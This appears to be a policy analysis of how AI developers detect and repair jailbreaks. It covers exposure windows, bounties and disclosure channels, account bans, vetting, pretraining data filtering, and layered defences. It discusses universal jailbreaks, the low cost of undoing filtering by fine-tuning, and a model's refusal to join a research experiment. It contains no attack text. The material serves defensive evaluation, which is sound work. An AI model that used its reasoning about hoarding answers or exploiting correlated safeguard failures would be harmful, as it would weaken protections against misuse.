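Once several models can do the same dangerous task, the argument can perversely justify weakening the safeguards on all but the least protected. Suppose that three equally capable models cost $100, $300 and $10,000 to jailbreak. FAR.AI's estimates suggest that the relative gap between companies can be at least this wide for some kinds of request. Attackers will pay only $100, so the developer of the best-protected model can truthfully say that cutting its own jailbreak cost to $100 would make no difference to them. If it does so and the second developer follows, all three models will cost $100 to jailbreak, and no developer will be able to raise the price of an attack by acting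 alone. If all three had instead matched the strongest safeguards, attackers would have had to pay $10,000.

Anthropic objected that a government policy of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases by leading developers. The switching argument has the opposite flaw, because under it a jailbreak would never count against any of several equally dangerous models.

A regulator could avoid this by dividing the total harm among the models that make it possible. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging what each model adds across every possible order of arrival. If three models are equally dangerous, the first to arrive adds all the harm and the other two add none. Each comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each developer answers for a third of the harm. A developer could still use the switching argument to decide which jailbreak to repair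 first, but not to reduce its own share to zero.

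## Repairing safeguards after a break

A jailbreak does more damage the longer it keeps working, so a developer that can't prevent every break can still limit the harm by repairing its safeguards quickly. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on quick repair. So does Anthropic's expectation that public universal jailbreaks will be available for at most one day in five to ten.

### From report to repair

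A developer can't begin a repair until it learns of the jailbreak. An outside researcher may report it, a contractor may find it on a forum or black market, or the developer's monitoring may flag suspicious conversations. Staff then reproduce the jailbreak to confirm that it works and judge how serious it is. This can take a long time if people disagree, as Anthropic and the US government did over Claude Fable 5.

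Next, the developer needs training data. A classifier trained on a single reported prompt might block that wording but miss a close variant, so Anthropic has a language model write many variations of each reported jailbreak and trains a new classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, sorted by date. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%, so the repair worked against attacks that weren't in its training data. But the red-teamers had designed those attacks against an older system, and they might have succeeded more often if they could have adapted to the repaired one.

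Anthropic needs 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it can take days. The company says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If a jailbreak exposes a fundamental weakness, Anthropic may have to develop a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

Finally, the developer should test the repaired system against the original jailbreak, new variants of it and older jailbreaks, since fixing one jailbreak can make an older one work again. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-6 Astra to check that it still blocked jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

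Repairs also complicate the red team's measurements before release. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, an imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get every request answered in one afternoon, before the next update, but the developer assumes a real attacker would spend most of the day on other parts of the project. Its experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so it updates the test system every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. If real attackers save answers for later, this test will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

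### Detection plus response

In his book *Time Based Security* (1999), the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a simple rule for judging a defence:

P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds an attacker back, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to respond. A safe that resists drills for 15 minutes is good enough if an alarm brings guards within 10, but much less useful if nobody checks on it until morning.

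Once a universal jailbreak is public, the safeguards hardly delay anyone. P is then the time attackers still need to finish their projects. If someone starts a 60-day project on the day of the break, the developer has 60 days to detect the jailbreak and fix the safeguards. If someone is already halfway through, the developer has 30. For a cyberattack that takes half a day, the developer has half a day. Anthropic could train and evaluate a new classifier in that time, but only if somebody noticed the jailbreak almost immediately and deployment took hours instead of days.

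Detection is harder to estimate. OpenAI reports that in difficult tests, GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples. If the monitor's misses were independent, an attacker would have a 0.03% chance of getting five cybersecurity requests in a row past it. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, so the real chance could be far higher.

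### Is a month fast enough?

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer's policies are to test the assistant before release, keep testing it afterwards, and correct the deployment within one month if a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold T. The developer can correct the deployment by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The paper calls the choice of one month arbitrary and uses a simulation to check whether a month is short enough. Simulated attackers start projects at random times and make slow progress against the safeguards. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on every attacker progresses as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. Attackers who are partway through a project keep the progress they have already made. With the paper's example inputs, the risk crosses the threshold T three months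 after the jailbreak appears.

Under Schwartau's rule, protection must last longer than detection and response combined. Here protection lasts three months and response takes one, so the developer has less than two months to detect the break. The month for response starts only when the developer identifies the growing risk.

The three-month figure depends mainly on how long projects take, how many attackers are already partway through one, how long they are willing to continue, and how far the risk was below T before the break. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers or make existing ones start sooner. The result would be much worse for a harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, because attackers could start after the jailbreak appeared and finish before the developer responded.

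Taking a month to repair safeguards can be too slow even when attackers' projects are long. In the earlier example of a 600-answer project, safeguards that added two hours to each request stretched the work from 60 days to 210, and the developer had set T at the damage from 0.01 successes a year. Suppose attackers are at every stage of their projects when a universal jailbreak appears. Each day of exposure gives them ten answers that would otherwise have taken three and a half days, which shortens the project by two and a half days. An attacker who has the jailbreak for 30 days without finishing needs 135 days in total instead of 210, and the share of attackers willing to continue long enough to finish rises from 3.0% to 10.5%.

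| Length of the exposure window | Expected successes from that year's attempts and the window's later effects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| 3 days | 0.006 |
| 10 days | 0.008 |
| 20 days | 0.010 |
| 30 days | 0.013 |
| 60 days | 0.022 |

A single 20-day window would use up almost all of the margin below T, and a month-long one would exceed it. Much of the added risk comes after the repair, because attackers keep the answers they got while the jailbreak worked, so a developer that watched only for successful attacks during the window would underestimate the damage.

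### The share of time a model is exposed

Over a longer period, repairs compete with new breaks. If each exposure window lasts F days and the next break comes B days after the repair, the model is exposed for this share of the time:

F / (F + B)

If a developer repairs each jailbreak after three days and the next break comes 27 days later, its safeguards are broken 10% of the time. For a developer that takes 27 days to repair each jailbreak and has three days until the next break, the share is 90%. Both repair one jailbreak a month, so the number of repairs alone is a poor measure of how well a developer is doing.

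Anthropic expects a public universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in five to ten. To meet that expectation, the jailbreak-free period after each repair must last at least four to nine times as long as the repair itself. A ten-day repair would require a gap of at least 40 to 90 days, and a three-day repair would require at least 12 to 27.

For this calculation, F starts when someone who might misuse the jailbreak finds it, but developers usually know only when they received a report. If an attacker used a jailbreak for 60 days before anyone reported it, and the developer then repaired it in three days, F would be 63 days. With a B of 27 days, the model would be exposed 70% of the time, but the developer's records would show 10%. If nobody ever reports the jailbreak, the records won't show any exposure from it.

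Anthropic thinks attackers are unlikely to keep a universal jailbreak to themselves for long, because they would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online. That is reasonable if most searchers find the same few weaknesses, but if there are many, defenders may well miss the one an attacker has found, as Anderson argued about software bugs.

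Even if a model's safeguards keep breaking, repairing them quickly can stop a long project. Suppose an attacker needs the model's help on 60 separate days, but the safeguards are broken for only three days out of every 30. The project would take 573 days. With the patience assumed in the 600-answer example, fewer than one attacker in 10,000 would continue that long.

However, an attacker who asks 200 questions a day could collect all 600 answers in one three-day window, but only if they know in advance what to ask. In a laboratory, the next question often depends on what has just gone wrong, so saved answers may be of limited use. In a cyberattack, a finished exploit keeps working after the developer repairs the jailbreak, until somebody fixes the software it targets.

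An attacker with several jailbreaks can use them one after another. 0DIN counted 11 for Fable 5. If each worked for three days before the developer repaired it, and no repair closed more than one, the 11 would last 33 days. Repairing whole families of jailbreaks at once therefore protects better than repairing them individually.

### Documented repairs

Developers publish few repair times, and the figures that exist cover different things.

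| Break | Time to repair |
|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | One business day |
| Jailbreaks that need only an adjusted classifier, by Anthropic's 2025 estimate | Often 1–10 days |
| Jailbreaks that need a new kind of defence, by the same estimate | Weeks to months |
| Amazon's technique against Claude Fable 5, 2026 | At most 18 days after the government's order |

The fastest repair was for an attack on an AI agent, not a misuse jailbreak. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, combined two software flaws with an attack that hijacks an agent. About half the time, this could have let an attacker control the computer systems that a user's agent was working with. Developers can often fix ordinary software flaws definitively, but retraining a classifier can only make a jailbreak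 less likely to work.

The repair of Fable 5 is the best documented. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. That rate applies only to Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different one. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

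Exposure to Amazon's technique ended when Anthropic switched the model off, well before the new classifier was ready. Withdrawing a model is the only response that works equally fast however hard the jailbreak is to fix, but its major drawback is that every user loses access.

AISI couldn't do a final retest of OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5's safeguards because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the released safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether the repairs worked against AISI's own universal jailbreak.

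OpenAI had more time to test its repairs for GPT-5.6. Four private red teams got access on June 3, 2026, about five weeks before the release, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. The flagship model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also hinder some legitimate users, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

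False alarms can accumulate if a developer widens its classifiers after every break. When Anthropic tested its repair method in 2025, the share of advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If ten repairs each added as much, the classifier would wrongly block more than half of these questions. Anthropic thought it could reduce these errors by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology, and its later classifiers refused very little ordinary traffic. But a developer may have to deploy a repair before there is time to make it precise. Anthropic gave a similar warning about a different Fable 5 safeguard, which restricts help with developing advanced AI models. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted the classifiers to new threats.

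### Bounties and reporting channels

Developers pay bounties so that people who find jailbreaks will report them instead of selling or publishing them. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and paid more for jailbreaks that were more effective and more widely applicable. The top payment works out to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work.

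A bounty has to compete with what attackers might pay. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets if they cost less than a novice could conceivably spend. They assume a novice has up to $30,000, which is more than Anthropic's top bounty. Most people who find a jailbreak would presumably rather sell it to Anthropic than to a criminal, but one determined buyer could have outbid the company. Anthropic said it would review the program if it found that jailbreaks were worth more than it paid.

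Many people who find a jailbreak have no good way to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws or had no such program. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad answer but not explain how they got it.

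Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, with screenshots that included instructions for building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. If a developer ignores a report, there is no repair time to measure, and the model remains exposed until the jailbreak stops working for some other reason.

Both authors have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper is describing his own experience. Still, anyone can check which programs exclude jailbreaks, and Gleave's complaint is notable because he has better contacts than most researchers. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

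Jailbreak bounties usually come with a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing them without the company's consent, even after they are fixed, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But permanent secrecy prevents outsiders from learning how long repairs take, and may stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

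Anthropic applies a different standard to flaws it finds in other people's software. In one version of its disclosure policy, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. Its newer reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to this standard. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The program doesn't pay for findings or cover biological or chemical weapons.

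Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them, alert every affected developer and set a limited period of secrecy. It would also publish how often each model is jailbroken and how long repairs take. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but developers don't have to respond.

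*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes giving much of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on other companies' models, and match the government's response to the danger. Government agencies can handle secret intelligence and put pressure on a developer that is slow to act. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, so an independent body would be better placed to judge how serious a contested jailbreak is.

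### If patching never ends

AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks even after OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6, and CNAS considers such weaknesses fundamental to machine learning. On this view, repairing one jailbreak only leads attackers to look for another, and a safety case that relies on repairs will always be out of date.

Defenders of repair reply that each new break can still take more effort than the last. AISI's comparison of two models' biological safeguards supports them, since the newer model took far longer to break. When OpenAI and AISI worked together in 2025, the two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, while others exposed configuration mistakes that let dangerous content bypass moderation entirely. By the end, AISI could build a universal jailbreak only with sophisticated techniques that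 set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

The evidence on safeguards against cyberattacks is less encouraging. GPT-5.6 was not clearly harder for AISI to break than GPT-5.5, although AISI had unusually detailed access to the newer system. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its Fable 5 documentation that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. These tests don't show a clear rise in the effort needed to break safeguards, and automated methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking may be reducing it.

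Making safeguards harder to break reduces exposure only if the work required grows faster than attackers' resources. Suppose a break takes 300 hours of work and attackers together spend ten hours a day looking for one. They find the next break about 30 days after each repair, so if repairs take three days, the model is exposed 9% of the time. If better safeguards raise the work required to 3,000 hours, exposure falls to 1%. But if automation also lets attackers do the equivalent of 100 hours of searching a day, exposure returns to 9%.

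Developers can also reduce exposure by closing each break sooner, even if breaks don't become rarer. If each new break comes 30 days after the last repair, cutting the exposure window from ten days to one would lower the share of time safeguards are broken from 25% to about 3%. To support a claim that exposure has fallen this way, a developer would have to publish when each serious jailbreak was first used (as far as it can tell from its logs), when it received the report, and when the repair passed a retest.

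## Protections that do not depend on refusal

Refusals and classifiers act on what a user types and what the model answers. A developer can also control who uses the model and what it learns in training, help potential victims defend themselves, and switch the model off. A jailbreak doesn't directly defeat any of these measures, but several of them depend on the same systems for spotting dangerous requests.

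### Account bans and identity checks

A developer that bans suspicious users is claiming that attackers will lose accounts faster than they can replace them. Identity checks support this claim by making each new account harder to get. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer tests bans separately from its other safeguards. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but each time the developer would have banned them, it tells them so and adds time to their scores. To decide how much time to add, it has a second red team try to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts estimate how well illegal methods would work, since testers can't try those.

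That estimate may not apply to people who copy a public jailbreak. Suppose inventing a jailbreak sets off 200 warnings, the developer bans each account after ten, and each new account takes two days to get. The inventor goes through 20 accounts and loses about 40 days. Someone who copies the finished jailbreak may set off no warnings and lose no time, so the developer should measure the delay separately for inventors and copiers.

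OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" because it can also affect people doing valuable defensive work. It has milder options for GPT-6 Astra. It trained the model with a second, stricter refusal setting, which it can turn on for accounts it considers risky. Under this setting, the model refuses most cybersecurity help that could serve either attackers or defenders. Companies that build products on Astra can also attach an identifier to each of their customers, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. The stricter setting still relies on refusal, so a good enough jailbreak might defeat it too.

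### Searching past conversations

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability for 30 days, even if a customer reaches the model through another company. It does this to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests, which are hard to recognise from a single exchange.

A public jailbreak can make reviews of stored conversations more effective. Once the developer knows the technique, it can search for earlier uses that went unnoticed and identify the people behind them. To show that such searches work, a developer could have testers carry out secret attacks and measure how many its reviewers find, how quickly, and how often they can trace the account to a real person.

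The 30-day limit on records matters for long projects. If the developer learns of a jailbreak on day 50 of an attacker's project, its records of the first 20 days are gone. It may still identify the attacker, but it won't know everything the attacker learned. For a cyberattack that takes half a day, searching the records may help the police but will probably come too late to prevent the damage.

Anthropic says it won't train models on the stored data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Businesses lose the most privacy, because consumer subscriptions already included a retention period, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out. A company that can't let a supplier store its data has to use a weaker model. Because OpenAI has kept its promises not to retain certain customers' data, it can't always explain in detail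 why its monitoring of Astra's own behaviour stopped a conversation. The missing data would presumably leave gaps in a later search for misuse too.

### Access for vetted users

Developers also reserve some abilities for people they trust. Approved cybersecurity organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a similar programme for biologists, who would get the model with its cybersecurity safeguards but without its biology and chemistry ones. Anthropic kept this split in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

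*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general models without the usual system-level blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red gives them models with special cybersecurity training. Applicants must verify their identity and sign legal statements, and since September individuals have also needed a hardware security key. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved security companies that use the models for their customers do not give those customers access.

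A safety case that relies on vetting has to show that the wrong people can't get approved and that approved users won't misuse their access or lose control of their accounts. A developer could pay testers to apply under false identities and to try to take over approved accounts. It could also check whether a random sample of approved users used the model for the work they described. A jailbreak doesn't help anyone get approved, but someone with a good enough jailbreak can skip vetting if the public can use the same model.

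### Guarded abilities and missing ones

A jailbreak can't unlock an ability that a model doesn't have. But the companies' documents show that the public versions of Fable and Astra have the dangerous abilities, and that only safeguards restrict their use.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A jailbreak can't give it that ability, but this protection covers only the requests that the classifiers catch. Fable 5 answers the rest, and it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos in the more than 95% of sessions where no classifier steps in.

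Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities would be more limited. The system card shows that this is a limit on permission rather than capability. The public version completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw), compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Someone who bypassed all of the public version's safeguards without making the model less capable could in principle get the same help as an approved user.

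Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests, but this doesn't show that it can't do the rest. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further, partly to reduce refusals, completed 95.0%. Yet on ExploitBench, a test of turning a known flaw into a full exploit, ordinary Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. Most of the gap between 1.5% and 95.0% is therefore probably due to willingness, not ability.

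A developer that claims its public model lacks an ability should give testers a version without safeguards and let them retrain it. If retraining doesn't produce the ability, a jailbreak won't either. The clearest recent example of a missing ability comes from the first two months of Project Glasswing, when the public had only weaker models. Anthropic also tried to weaken one ability within a public model, and "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, according to a headline in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*.

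### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This lowered the model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, without reducing its useful abilities.

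Filtering pretraining data is especially attractive for open-weight models, since users can remove refusals and classifiers. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from AISI and several universities, tested filtering on models that predict hidden parts of a protein in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins, then compared how well the models predicted hidden parts of proteins, the effects of mutations, and which parts of a protein touch.

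The filter worked as intended, and it worked better on larger models. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins made 99% of that improvement on other proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. But most of the loss was on retroviruses, and filtering hardly worsened the largest model's mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza.

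The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models, or trained them further, on the proteins missing from their training data. The table shows how much computing they needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting missing parts of proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the costs use the study's assumption of about $3.30 per exaFLOP.

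| Model size | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

AISI called filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" when it published these results on October 26. The cost of fine-tuning rises with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. That cost doesn't include finding the right data, which is mostly public for proteins but may not be for other subjects. The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody knows how to convert a change in those predictions into a change in risk.

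Fine-tuning can also undo the protection that a language model gets from filtered training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than models with only refusal training can withstand. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the protection for less than $100.

A public jailbreak can't restore what a filter removed, although users may be able to paste some of the missing information into their prompts. Filtering should also last longer in a model whose developer keeps the weights, because outsiders can't freely retrain it. But vetted researchers lose the ability too. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that avoids this by concentrating the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can cut out of the public version and keep for trusted users.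 If this worked on a model as large as Fable, the public version would lack the ability rather than have it behind safeguards.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool

Some developers of specialised biological software publish a paper about it but keep the software private. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach, with tiers of access based on how risky each tool is and how well a user can show a legitimate need. Both approaches protect less if outsiders can cheaply build their own copy of the tool.

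*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily AI coding agents could rebuild molecule and protein design tools. The agents got each tool's paper or just its abstract, the original training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. Claude Opus 5 matched a closed-source tool for designing molecules on the one measure the researchers scored. On ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, it averaged 109.5% of the original's score, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 92%. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, and GPT-5.6 Sol got a high score only by returning known protein structures. An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool.

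These results overstate the threat because a copy that matches the original on one measure may be worse on others, and because the researchers supplied data that a cautious developer could withhold. But newer agents are better at this. SecureBio tested Astra before its release and found that it was the first model to generate usable protein designs within the limits of the design task.

Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in the experiment. If that refusal is all that keeps Fable from rebuilding another party's restricted tool, jailbreaking Fable also weakens the access controls on that tool. Attackers may not need a jailbreak, since the other agents did the work without one.

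### Defences in society

Better defences reduce the damage from an attack whichever AI model the attacker uses. In the uplift model by Clymer and colleagues, these defences lower either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. A public jailbreak can't reopen a flaw that a company has already fixed, though it may help someone find another.

OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*. Its researchers have used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system, any of which could let an intruder gain greater control of a computer. But credits and discoveries don't show that anyone is safer. Project Glasswing produced reports of flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could patch them.

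Tests against well-defended systems give more direct evidence. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra got from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Hardening helps a great deal, but a safety case can't assume that it will stop a model like Astra.

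### Withdrawing the model

A developer that keeps control of its model can promise to switch it off if other protections fail. A jailbreak doesn't weaken this promise and may be the reason to carry it out. The developer can support the promise by naming who decides, stating what would trigger a shutdown, and rehearsing it. The June 2026 suspension showed that Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline for everyone, but the government ordered it, so it isn't evidence of what the company would do on its own.

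In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was voluntarily pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. The announcement came the day after OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level. Pausing was much easier than withdrawing the model after release would be, because no customers depended on it yet. Withdrawal also can't take back the answers that attackers already have.

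### Do several layers make up for weak ones?

Developers often answer news of a jailbreak by pointing out that refusals are only one layer of protection. Suppose there are three layers, and each stops 90% of attacks on its own. The share of attacks that gets through all of them is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

where P(2 | 1) is the chance that an attack passes layer 2 given that it has passed layer 1. If the layers are independent, all three terms are 10%, and only 0.1% of attacks get through. If half of the attacks that pass layer 1 also pass both of the others, 5% do.

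| Overlap between the layers | Attacks that get through | Average attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Half of the attacks that pass layer 1 pass the others too | 5% | 20 |
| All of the attacks that pass layer 1 pass the others too | 10% | 10 |

An attacker facing only one such layer would need ten attempts on average. Adding two heavily overlapping layers raises this to only 20, whereas adding two independent ones raises it to 1,000. These figures are for finding a jailbreak, not for using a published one.

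Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts in a test that OpenAI ran without the model's classifiers, so the figure measures only the model's own refusals. Judging the strength of the whole system also requires knowing how many of the remaining 8.5% the classifiers would catch.

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but two systems can still miss the same disguised requests if they are trained on similar examples. Some of Astra's classifiers read the model's internal activity while it writes and pause the answer if the pattern looks dangerous. Another system then checks the content. If a prompt gets Astra to process a harmful request as harmless, its internal activity may look harmless too. Bans and searches of past conversations often begin with a warning from a classifier, so they can fail when the classifier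 does. Identity checks are more likely to be independent because they examine the person rather than the prompt.

To show that its layers fail independently, a developer has to run every layer on every test attack, including attacks that an earlier layer has already blocked. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 attacks get past the model's refusals. A classifier that misses 10% of all attacks should miss about 100 of these if it is independent. If it misses 500, the developer can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how many attacks get past both layers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get past the whole system, the developer needs about 3,000 varied attacks with no successes. Some of those attacks should come from testers who know about all the layers and try to defeat them together, as a serious attacker would.

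### Who bears the costs

Independent layers block more harmless requests than layers that make the same mistakes. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 5.9% when their errors are independent and 2% when they all block the same requests.

Much of this burden falls on researchers and defenders. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also aims to block penetration testing, in which experts attack a client's systems with permission, until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Because Fable refused in the ReproBAIT experiment, researchers studying how well access controls work got no result for one of the strongest models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

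Vetting can remove some of these obstacles, but it favours people who work for recognised organisations and can prove it. OpenAI says individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak, though approval isn't automatic. The company is also restricting access from places it considers high-risk. A volunteer in one of these places may maintain software that companies worldwide depend on, and would have to defend it with a weaker model than an attacker could use with a jailbreak.
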